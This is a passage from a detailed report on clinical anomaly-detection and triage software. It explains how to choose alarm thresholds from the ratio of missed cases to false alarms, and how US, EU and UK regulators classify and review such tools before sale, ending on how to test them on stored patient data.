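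A tool's use can change without any change to its code. If radiologists stop reading unflagged scans, a worklist tool has become a rule-out tool, regardless of its label. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a 2026 report about language models, notes that greater autonomy or more influence over clinical decisions may create a new intended purpose. The threshold set for the original use would then be wrong too. *Doctor's Orders*, a 2024 study of chest X-ray software, recommends high cutoffs for confirming a diagnosis that doctors already think likely, and low ones for screening large populations.

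Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated the rule-out case at two thresholds. They ran a single-condition detector, which scores the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 stored mammograms and removed those with low scores from the radiologists' simulated queue. The higher threshold removed 75% of the mammograms, including 223 from women with cancer. The lower one removed 36%, including 49 from women with cancer. Radiologists had caught 141 of the cancers removed at the higher threshold and 30 of those removed at the lower one. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher would therefore save 44,093 readings and miss 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught, or about one for every 400 readings saved.

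The losses might be smaller in practice, because radiologists with fewer scans to read may find more of the cancers in them. If they caught 30% of the cancers they previously overlooked, the cautious threshold would not reduce detections overall, but the true figure is unknown.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a patient has the condition with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case. Leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN, since it does harm only if the patient is ill. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is the better choice when

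(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinician should act when the probability of a true case exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A ratio of 4 to 1 gives a threshold of 20%, and 99 to 1 gives 1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to either harm.

People find it hard to say how many times worse one harm is than another, but the ratio can be calculated from the number of procedures they would accept to find one case. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%, which means this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

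C_FN should include only the harm that acting would have prevented, so a better treatment justifies a lower threshold. Vickers and colleagues consider a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It does more good than harm only for patients whose risk exceeds 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. When early action doesn't help, the alarm isn't worthwhile at any threshold. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* cites a trial in which a rising blood marker for ovarian cancer led doctors to start chemotherapy sooner, but patients lived no longer.

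### Comparing two tools

The same ratio can show which of two tools is better. Net benefit counts the true alarms and subtracts the false ones, after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, n the number of patients, and p is now the probability threshold from the rule above. At a threshold of 5%, p/(1 − p) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms offset one true alarm. A tool that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero.

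Tool A is the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Tool B has 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity. They could be rival products or one model set at two different alarm thresholds. In this example, 100 of 10,000 patients have the condition.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 297 | 9,900 |
| Net benefit at 19 to 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0054 | −0.0421 |
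| Net benefit at 99 to 1 | 0.0080 | 0.0067 | 0 |

Tool A finds 20 more cases than tool B but raises 693 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case is worse than 693/20, or about 35, false alarms. Net benefit calculations give the same result. B has the higher net benefit if a missed case is counted as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and A has the higher net benefit if it is counted as 99 times as bad. B's net benefit of 0.0054 is equivalent to finding 54 cases per 10,000 patients with no false alarms.

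The choice between A and B depends on whether the extra alarms from A are worth raising. At 19 to 1, an alarm is worth raising if it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Of the 713 alarms that A adds to B's total, only 20 are right, or 2.8%, which is below that threshold. A's overall positive predictive value of 8.3% is above the threshold, but this shows only that A is better than no tool.

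The answer also changes with prevalence. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, A finds 200 more cases than B but raises 630 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed case is worse than about three false alarms. A hospital could reasonably use a low threshold in the clinic and a higher one for general admissions.

Many studies pick the threshold with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) instead of choosing a ratio between missed cases and false alarms. The bolder threshold in the mammogram simulation came from this method. The index still implies a ratio, because it gives one percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity. Among 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence, a point of sensitivity is one patient and a point of specificity is 99, so the index treats one missed case as equal to 99 false alarms. At 10% prevalence, it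 treats one missed case as equal to only nine false alarms, even though the disease is just as dangerous.

### Why an anomaly score is not a probability

The cost rule needs a probability, and a strict anomaly detector does not produce one. The vital-signs detector described earlier calculates −log f(x), where f(x) measures how common a reading x is among stable patients. Working out the chance that a patient is ill also requires the prevalence, π, and g(x), which measures how common the reading is among ill patients:

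probability of illness = π × g(x) ÷ [π × g(x) + (1 − π) × f(x)]

A detector trained only on normal data has learned how often a reading occurs in healthy patients, but not how often it occurs in ill ones. It therefore gives the same anomaly score to two readings that each occur in one healthy patient in 1,000. If 1% of patients are ill and the first reading occurs in one ill patient in ten, a patient who has it is ill with a probability of about 50%. If the second reading comes from a loose sensor and is as rare among ill patients as among healthy ones, the probability is still 1%.

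Single-condition detectors often produce a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability but may not be one. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then be told his risk is 4%, and might decline a biopsy.

A hospital can calibrate the detector's score on local patients whose true condition it already knows. Staff run the detector on these patients' stored data, group the patients by score and count how many in each group were ill. If 30 of the 600 patients with scores between 6 and 7 were ill, a score in that range means a risk of about 5%. A hospital willing to accept 19 false alarms to find one ill patient would set its threshold there.

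Calibration takes a lot of data, since 10,000 patients at 1% prevalence include only 100 ill ones across all the score groups. Adding ill patients to the sample helps, but the hospital must then correct for it. If half the sample is ill, a score group that is also half ill corresponds to a risk of only 1% on a ward with 1% prevalence. Calibration also can't separate patients who share a score. If a patient with a loose sensor and a patient with early sepsis both score 6.5, they are assigned the same average risk.

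The other remedy needs no data from ill patients, so it suits rare diseases. The hospital runs the detector on, say, 1,000 local cases that it has confirmed as normal and sets the threshold at the score that 30 of them exceed. The false alarm rate should then be about 3%, although with a sample of this size it could plausibly be between 2% and 4%. The normal cases should match the patients the tool will be used on, including their ages, and they should be local because a threshold that works at one hospital may fail at another.

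Fixing the false alarm rate doesn't show the hospital how many cases the system will miss, so the hospital can't calculate net benefit or tell whether 3% is a good choice. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* mentions a children's sepsis competition that ranked models by sensitivity at a fixed maximum false-positive rate. A hospital can do the same once it has collected data on even a modest number of ill patients.

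### How many alarms staff can review

Suppose a radiology department takes 400 scans a day and has time to review 12 flagged scans. It can flag at most 3% of scans, however it weighs missed cases against false alarms. At 1% prevalence, tool A would flag about 43 scans a day and tool B about 15, so both would exceed the limit.

Even an average of 12 flags a day is too many, because the number varies from day to day. If flags arrive independently, about four days in ten will bring more than 12. To stay within the limit on 19 days out of 20, the department would need an average of about 7.7 flags a day, or 1.9% of scans. Otherwise staff will have to leave some flags unread on busy days, and the time of day may largely determine which patients they skip.

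*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a practical way to consider workload when choosing a threshold. Developers show the clinical team a table of the number of alarms, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds, and the team chooses one. Some of these thresholds are set to produce a certain number of alarms per true case, such as two or three. At 1% prevalence, tool A raises 12 alarms per true case and tool B about five, both well above that target.

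A workload limit shows how many flags staff can review, but not how many would be best for patients. If the cost ratio favours more flags than the department can review, the hospital could pay for more reviewing time or narrow the intended use to a group with higher prevalence, where each review would be more likely to find a real case. It could also simulate the whole care pathway first, with realistic arrival times, staffing and delays. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of at least 886 studies of decision-support tools included such a simulation.

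### Who should set the cost ratio

One option is to infer the ratio from what doctors already do. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) uses a ratio of 162 to 1 for breast screening in the United States. Earlier research calculated this ratio by assuming that experienced radiologists already balance the two errors in the best way. For Europe, where two radiologists usually read each mammogram and call back fewer women, the paper estimates a ratio of 111 to 1.

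They then applied the European ratio to a Norwegian simulation in which software ruled out half of all mammograms. From the published rates, this would avoid about 107 false recalls per 10,000 mammograms but miss about three cancers. At 111 to 1, missing three cancers is as bad as 333 false recalls, far more than the 107 avoided, so the software would make screening worse.

This approach has the advantage of using real decisions, but it assumes those decisions are good. If radiologists call women back partly because they fear being sued, the ratio includes that fear as if it were harm to patients. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the American estimate varies with the statistical model and ignores differences between groups of patients. Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and to justify, economically or ethically. They want the threshold set through a wider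 discussion that includes patients' preferences, legal limits and the supply of radiologists.

Patients have a strong claim to a say in the threshold, since they bear most of the harm from false alarms and missed cases and differ in how they weigh the two. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) argues that built-in thresholds are ethically problematic for this reason.

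A separate threshold for each patient would be hard to run on a shared worklist, where lowering the threshold for one person makes another wait longer. It is also often unnecessary, because the hospital can use a single threshold to select scans for a second look and patients can then decide whether to have a biopsy, provided the clinician has a calibrated probability to discuss with them. This doesn't work for rule-out software, because a patient whose scan nobody reads never has that discussion. Patients would need a say before the hospital starts using the software, perhaps through a panel that helps set the ratio or a right to opt out.

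Every alarm threshold trades deaths against anxious weeks, whether or not anyone writes down the ratio. Some people will object to choosing one, because these are different kinds of harm and it seems wrong to say that enough anxious weeks add up to a death. But a hospital that refuses to choose and uses the Youden index still accepts a ratio, because the index implies one.

Other objections to net benefit are harder to answer. It adds up harms without regard to who suffers them, so a tool that misses cases mainly in one ethnic group can score as well as one that misses them evenly across groups. *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* reports that the 50 women in its eight discussion groups expected AI to perform equally well for everyone screened. The formula also gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first, although alarm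 fatigue probably makes later ones more harmful. It leaves out reading time as well. When the Norwegian simulation ruled out 70% of mammograms, the researchers' measure fell by only about a tenth, which a screening service short of radiologists might accept.

For these reasons it is safer to use a range of ratios than a single one, and to show the numbers of true alarms, missed cases and false alarms for each patient group alongside the net benefit. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 study of cell samples, evaluated its model at thresholds from 5% to 30%, or ratios from 19 to 1 down to about 2.3 to 1. Clinicians and patients choosing between tools A and B would not need to agree on a number if all their answers were between 10 and 30, because B is better throughout that range. If some said 20 and others 60, they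 would disagree about which tool to buy, and more test data would not resolve the disagreement.

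## What regulators require before the tool is sold

Once a maker has settled the intended use and the threshold, it must satisfy a regulator or show that medical device law does not cover the software before it can sell the tool. In the United States, whether the law covers the software depends mainly on what data it reads and how fast someone must act on its output.

### Which software counts as a device in the United States

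Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software that supports clinical decisions now falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as treatment guidelines.
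3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA published new guidance on these criteria in January 2026, replacing its 2022 version. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained the changes in a March webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*.

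Most anomaly detectors fail the first criterion because they analyze scans, heart tracings or streams of vital signs. The FDA generally doesn't count routine vital-sign readings from separate visits as a pattern, but it does count repeated measurements, even if the software takes them from the patient's record. One of its examples of a device is software that takes hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the record and warns staff of deterioration.

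The webinar paired examples of software that the FDA intends to leave alone with close relatives that it will still regulate.

| Left alone | Still regulated | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same events within the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Drafts a report, with a suggested diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings | 1 |
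| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury or in another emergency | 4 |

The device law still covers the software in the left-hand column, because it gives one specific answer instead of a list of options and so fails the third criterion. The FDA has said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. A maker relying on this is relying on agency policy, which the FDA could withdraw without a vote in Congress.

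In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third criterion as excluding software for time-critical decisions. It now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion instead, because a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. The change matters because the new leniency covers only failures of the third criterion. If time pressure still counted under that criterion, the maker of a sepsis alarm might argue that the leniency covered the alarm. According to Faruq and Deoras, software that raises an alarm when it detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, is a device that fails both the third and fourth criteria.

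The cutoff for time pressure is less clear. In the paired examples, a 24-hour prediction fails and a 90-day prediction passes, with no cutoff given between them. The officials say the FDA considers time pressure along with the degree of automation, so the maker of a tool that predicts trouble a week ahead could argue that it should pass.

A strict anomaly detector that used only occasional blood tests and clinic readings might pass the first criterion, but it would probably struggle with the fourth, because telling a doctor only that a patient's results are unusual gives them very little to review. The FDA recommends that makers describe the method, data and validation in plain language and that the output include relevant facts about the patient.

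### The Sepsis ImmunoScore order

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, according to a notice on radiology software in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and honest labelling. Class II devices also need special controls written for their type. Class III devices need full premarket approval because general and special controls would not give enough assurance of safety. The maker of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device can ask the FDA to create a class for it through a De Novo request. If the agency agrees, later makers of similar products must follow the same controls.

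FDA (2024) granted such a request for Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024, under file number DEN230036, and created a device type called "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis" (21 CFR 880.6316). The product detects only sepsis. It uses up to 22 items from a patient's health record to produce a risk score and assign the patient to one of four categories, based on the risk of having sepsis now or developing it within 24 hours.

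Its intended use is limited to patients in hospital or the emergency department whose clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Sepsis should be much more common in that group than among all admissions, so the authorisation is poor evidence for a tool that scores everyone on a ward, even if both used the same model.

The order matches each risk with measures to reduce it.

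| Risk | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| The algorithm puts a patient in too high a category, leading to unnecessary treatment, or too low a one, leading to delayed or ineffective treatment | Clinical and non-clinical testing, software checks and hazard analysis, labelling, management after sale |
| The model is biased or does not work well enough in the intended patients | Clinical testing, labelling, management after sale |
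| Users rely on the device too much or misread its results | Human factors testing, labelling, explanatory information on screen |
| Data are poor or missing, or the equipment is unsupported | Clinical and non-clinical testing, software checks and hazard analysis, labelling, management after sale |

The seven special controls turn this table into duties:

1. **Clinical testing.** The test data must come from representative patients and include the range of data quality likely in practice. The maker must justify the reference standard clinically and describe how reviewers applied it. It must report measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value, with separate results for study sites, demographic groups and data systems. Training and test data must be distinct, the performance goals need a clinical justification, and the maker must report all adverse events.
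2. **Non-clinical testing.** The maker must show what happens to the score when inputs change slightly or are missing, and that a risk score moves consistently in one direction as risk rises.
3. **Software verification, validation and hazard analysis.**
4. **Human factors testing.** Intended users must be able to use the device and interpret its results correctly and safely in the intended setting.
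5. **Information on screen.** The display must include what users need to interpret the output.
6. **Labelling.** The label must describe the development and test data, the results, the groups for whom the device may work less well and the situations in which it may underperform. It must warn against using the output as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis, or for monitoring treatment.
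7. **A performance plan after sale.** The maker must monitor performance in real use, look for the causes of any change, assess the effect on safety and tell users how the device is currently performing.

The second control is a missing-data test. When a blood test has not come back, software may fill the gap with a typical value, which makes a sick patient look healthier. A hospital where results arrive slowly would then miss more cases than expected from the published sensitivity. Buyers should ask any vendor for this test, including those whose products belong to other classes.

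The order sets no minimum sensitivity and no maximum number of false alarms. The maker has to justify its performance goals to the FDA's reviewers, so the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms remains a matter of judgement. The risk table also omits alarm fatigue, although the device type's definition allows for alarms. The table covers the risk that a false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment for that patient, but not the risk that a nurse tired by alarms responds late to the next patient's.

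There is a similar gap for automation bias. The FDA lists management after sale as a remedy for three of the four risks, but not for overreliance. A maker could therefore meet the seventh control by tracking the model's accuracy for years without checking whether doctors had come to rely on it too much. Human factors tests before sale cannot replace that check, because people in a short test know they are being watched and have not had months to get used to the tool.

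### The class for heart tracings

The FDA created a comparable class, "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" (21 CFR 870.2380), for Viz HCM, which checks ECGs that patients are already having for signs of a single condition, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle). The class was in use well before its Federal Register notice, which *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's list of updates, dates to 10 September 2026. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, a page in a consultancy's database, lists seven product codes in the class, for conditions including coronary artery disease, high blood pressure and a weakly pumping heart.

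FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* contains the text of the class. Most of the class's controls resemble those for sepsis software, but there are some differences.

| | Sepsis software | Heart-tracing software |
|---|---|---|
| Test sites | Representative patients; no minimum number of sites | At least three geographically diverse sites that played no part in training |
| Performance goals | Clinically justified | Justified by the risks of follow-up testing |
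| Missing inputs | Specific test required | No specific test |
| Warning about negative results | Output must not be the sole basis for deciding whether sepsis is present | Users must not treat the lack of a finding as ruling out follow-up |
| Performance plan after sale | Required | Not required |

Devices in the heart-tracing class face the stronger rule on external validation but don't require a performance plan after sale. This omission is hard to justify technically, because ECG machines and patient populations change too. The FDA may have considered the plan less necessary because a doctor has weeks to order an ultrasound after a heart-muscle alert but may have only hours to respond to a sepsis alert. But missed cases are harder to notice when a disease develops slowly, which is a reason for more monitoring.

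The evidence for Viz HCM shows how much discretion the controls leave. In a test on 3,196 ECGs, 291 of them from patients with the condition, sensitivity was 68.4% and specificity was 99.1%. Of the 224 alarms in the test, 199 (89%) were right, but the FDA summary gives a positive predictive value of 13.7%, calculated for a prevalence of 0.2%. At that prevalence, 20 of every 10,000 patients would have the condition. The tool would flag about 14 of them, miss six and raise about 86 false alarms. Publishing the lower figure was right, and buyers should look for the equivalent figure in every product's documents.

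All three test hospitals were in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem, so "geographically diverse" overstates how varied the locations were. Sensitivity still ranged from 73.9% at one Boston hospital to 57.5% in Salem, and it was 61.2% for women and 75.0% for men. The groups are small, so the true gaps could be narrower or wider, but a hospital with mostly female patients would be unwise to plan around the headline figure of 68.4%.

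The reference standard also has weaknesses. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's records, and a second checked only 60 cases. Reviewers could confirm a patient as free of the condition if the chart didn't mention it, even though the tool is meant to find undiagnosed patients. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about six of the 2,905 patients recorded as negative might have had the disease. That is too few to change the specificity much, but if the tool flagged all six, about a quarter of its 25 recorded false alarms were correct.

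In its summary of benefit and risk, the FDA names missed cases as the primary risk, then oddly describes the tool's specificity as high enough to address it. Specificity doesn't measure how many cases the tool misses. The agency also makes the better argument that the tool runs alongside ordinary care and that follow-up tests carry little risk.

### Clearance by similarity

Few makers go through the De Novo process. Innolitics counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised from April to June 2026, and 84 of them used the 510(k) route. This route requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. Broadly, the two must have the same intended use, any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the evidence must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one.

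Comparing each new device with an earlier one means the FDA does not have to reconsider each type of product from the beginning. But performance could slowly decline, because each new device can become the comparison for the next. Suppose reviewers accept a product that misses two more patients in every hundred than its predecessor, because a test of ordinary size can't reliably detect so small a difference. After five such rounds, the newest product could miss ten more in every hundred than the first. Special controls provide some protection, because every product in the class has to meet them. A control that set a fixed minimum performance would provide more, but neither the sepsis class nor the heart-tracing class has one.

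The requirement to show similarity to an earlier device also favours tools for one named condition. The heart-tracing class covers software that identifies "a single condition", so a strict anomaly detector that flags any unusual ECG would not fit. FDA defines its class for scan-triage software as products that prioritise time-sensitive images and provide no other information from the image analysis. The agency's database lists 18 clearances in this class for one manufacturer, Aidoc. The maker of a detector for "anything abnormal" would struggle to find a suitable earlier device, and struggle more to assemble test cases for every abnormality that matters. Visensia, the vital-signs index, shows that strict detectors can enter the US market, but it combines five familiar measurements and its maker has a much simpler claim to prove.

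Even within a class, the details of the use matter. Tempus received clearance in August 2026 for software that looks for signs of high blood pressure in the lungs. According to *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026), the software is for patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the disease. It isn't for repeated monitoring or for ECGs with a paced rhythm. A hospital that ran it on every ECG would be using it on patients the clearance doesn't cover.

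Software that writes a free-text description of a scan has no fixed list of findings against which to count errors, which is a new form of the "any abnormality" problem. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper creates no new duties, so makers of such tools still have to work with the existing classes.

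### Changes approved in advance

A maker that retrains its model may need a new clearance, since the FDA's decision applied to the old version. The maker can avoid this by asking the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the original product. The plan describes the intended changes and how each will be made and tested, and includes an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without another submission.

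For the imaginary head-scan detector in the previous section, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals. The maker would test each version on the same scans, kept out of training, and release it only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above agreed limits in every age group. Adding children to the intended use would fall outside such a plan and require a new submission.

Predetermined change control plans are already in use for related products. FDA cleared Heartvue.ai's software for measuring heart scans, which is not an anomaly detector, with such a plan about five and a half months after submission, according to *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform* (Hodson, 2026). FDA's list of updates for June 2026 includes a class of quantitative imaging software whose name ends "With Predetermined Change Control Plan".

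An update that follows the maker's plan can still cause problems for a hospital. Retraining may raise all the anomaly scores, so that a local threshold that used to flag 3% of scans now flags 5%. In a department that takes 400 scans a day, the tool would then flag 20 scans instead of 12, with no change in the patients. Before signing a contract, the hospital should find out whether it will be told about each update, whether it can test the new version first and whether it can go back to the old one.

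### The European Union

In the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decisions could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors vital signs is in class IIb if changes in those signs could mean immediate danger. A ward deterioration detector would normally be at least IIb, and a brain-bleed detector could be IIb or III, depending on its intended use.

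For devices in class IIa or higher, a notified body has to assess the maker's quality system and technical documents. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities appoint to do this work. Europe has no central agency that decides on each product as the FDA does.

The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, this usually means showing that the output is related to the condition, that the software calculates the output correctly, and that the results are clinically useful in the intended patients. The maker can use published studies, its own tests or, under strict conditions, data from an equivalent device. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation. After sale, the maker must keep collecting clinical data and update the evaluation's conclusions.

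Two products with CE marks may have had very different scrutiny. Under the older rules, makers could put much diagnostic software in class I and declare its compliance themselves. A 2023 amendment allows some of these products to stay on the market until the end of 2028 if, among other conditions, their design and purpose don't change significantly. A buyer can often tell the difference from the label. A four-digit number beside the CE mark identifies the notified body, and a mark without a number usually means the maker certified the product itself.

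The AI Act of 2024 adds further duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, or a safety component of such a device. That covers nearly every tool discussed here. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, check that training and test data are relevant and representative, and keep technical records. The system must log events automatically and be suitably accurate and secure. It must also allow effective human oversight, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Hospitals will also have duties, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system.

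As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act as adopted set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and the following month it proposed removing medical devices from the group to which the high-risk duties apply directly. A maker planning a launch for late 2027 should work from the current consolidated text of the Act, because the starting date could determine whether the product needs the extra documents at launch. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, whatever happens to the AI Act.

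### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's rules are based on the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented the older European directives, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The device classes inherited from those directives are lenient on software, much of which could enter class I on the manufacturer's own declaration. The MHRA has been reforming the system in stages and has said it wants to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many products with a CE mark, so in practice the European standard applies to a large share of the market.

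Since June 2025, the MHRA has held manufacturers selling in Great Britain to stricter rules on collecting safety data, looking for trends and reporting serious incidents after sale. These rules suit detectors, whose errors depend so much on local patients and staff, but they can't help patients harmed by a bad tool before anyone reports a problem.

The MHRA's main experiment is the AI Airlock, which it started in 2024. Makers bring real products, and the agency works with them and the health service to find out what evidence would answer a difficult regulatory question. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved, so a vendor that presents it as a safety endorsement is overstating it.

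### Do the rules ask too little or delay too much?

Critics argue that regulators require too little before a product reaches the market. Neither the sepsis class nor the heart-tracing class requires evidence that patients do better when clinicians use the tool, and few authorised devices have a trial that measured this. Public documents often contain little information as well, and most of the AI devices covered by *Benefit-Risk Reporting* had no published safety results. The Radiological Society of North America, which represents more than 52,000 imaging professionals, objected to loosening the US rules, citing the lack of prospective trials (RSNA, 2026).

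The case for faster access deserves an answer, though it comes mainly from makers, who stand to gain from it. ImmunoScore's maker waited 333 days for a decision, against a legal target of 120, although some of that time may have been spent answering the FDA's questions. Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It also says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, far less than in Europe or the United Kingdom, and blames regulation for the difference. In its petition to the FDA, described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company adds that makers often offer American hospitals a reduced version of their products, limited to narrow tasks.

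Heavier use elsewhere does not show that patients there are better off, and hospitals' budgets and payment rules could explain part of the difference in use. But if a good detector finds strokes that tired doctors miss, each month of delay also harms patients. That harm is harder to count than the harm from a bad tool, because no one files a report when a hospital lacks the software.

Harrison.ai proposed that a maker with one clearance should be able to sell later products without a new review if they fell within four types of radiology software, including triage tools. Makers would have had to follow the existing special controls and run a monitoring plan after sale, with transparency and training measures. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea and that the FDA rejected it on 1 April 2026.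 The agency later listed another Federal Register notice, on 16 September, with the same title as the earlier one, and makers should read it before relying on the April decision.

The FDA's strongest argument came from its review of all the products it had cleared over several years under one code for detection software. It had put every one of those applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from makers with an earlier clearance, so past success did not guarantee that the next submission would be sound.

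The agency also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. In breast screening, doctors often need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one, so the patient has already had the procedure by the time anyone learns that the software was wrong. Missed cases are even harder to notice, as the adverse event reports suggest.

A rough calculation shows what the two sides need to establish. Let q be the share of tools that would do net harm, H the yearly harm from each, and L the number of years before someone notices and withdraws it. Let B be the yearly benefit of a good tool and T the delay that review causes, in years. If review catches every harmful tool, it does more good than harm when

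q × H × L > (1 − q) × B × T

Suppose that a harmful tool does as much harm as a good tool does good, and that review takes six months. If one tool in ten is harmful, review is worthwhile only if the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for more than four and a half years. If one in three is harmful, the threshold is one year. In practice, reviewers miss some harmful tools, which weakens the case for review, but they also push makers to improve others.

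Nobody has good estimates of q or L. The FDA's holds suggest that flawed evidence is common, though a badly tested product may still work. L is probably long for missed cases and shorter for frequent false alarms, which staff notice within days. The case for review before sale is therefore strongest for rule-out software and any tool whose lack of an alert people will trust. It is weakest for a second-look tool at a hospital that already checks its unflagged scans, where faster access with strict monitoring might serve patients better.

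## Testing the model on stored patient data

A regulator mostly judges the maker's own tests, so a hospital that wants to know how a detector will perform on its patients needs another test. Stored records are the place to start, because nobody's care depends on the result and the outcomes are already known. The tester runs the software on past scans or readings and compares its alarms with what the patients turned out to have. The order of the steps matters:

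1. Fix the software version and the alarm threshold.
2. Draw consecutive patients who match the intended use, from hospitals that played no part in building the model.
3. Decide which patients had the condition, without looking at the tool's output.
4. Run the tool and count the true alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correctly unflagged patients.
5. Repeat the count for each subgroup, such as age group, sex, scanner and type of abnormality.

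### Fixing the threshold first

If a tester tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. This practice is common in research on strict anomaly detectors. Mahé and colleagues found it in ten of the 33 brain-scan studies they examined.

These studies mostly measure success with the Dice score, which compares the area the detector marks with the area an expert outlined:

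Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (marked area + true area)

A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. If the lesion and the marked area each cover 100 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) and share 50, the score is 0.5. In the review, the best tumour score was 0.85 when the threshold was chosen on the test data and 0.77 when it was chosen another way. Those scores come from different studies, so the gap may have other causes.

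Frotscher and colleagues compared thresholds tuned on the test set with thresholds fixed in advance, using the same scans. The choice made little difference for large lesions. For multiple sclerosis, whose lesions are small, one detector's score fell from 0.058 to 0.015 when the threshold had to be fixed in advance. Tuning the threshold on a test set that contains a single disease in effect assumes that the patient's diagnosis is known before the detector is used.

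### Choosing the patients

Many patients have more than one scan, so if developers split a collection by scan instead of by patient, the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. The test then partly measures how well the model has memorised individuals. For example, a detector that stores features of normal scans will raise few false alarms on a patient's second normal scan if it has already stored features from the first.

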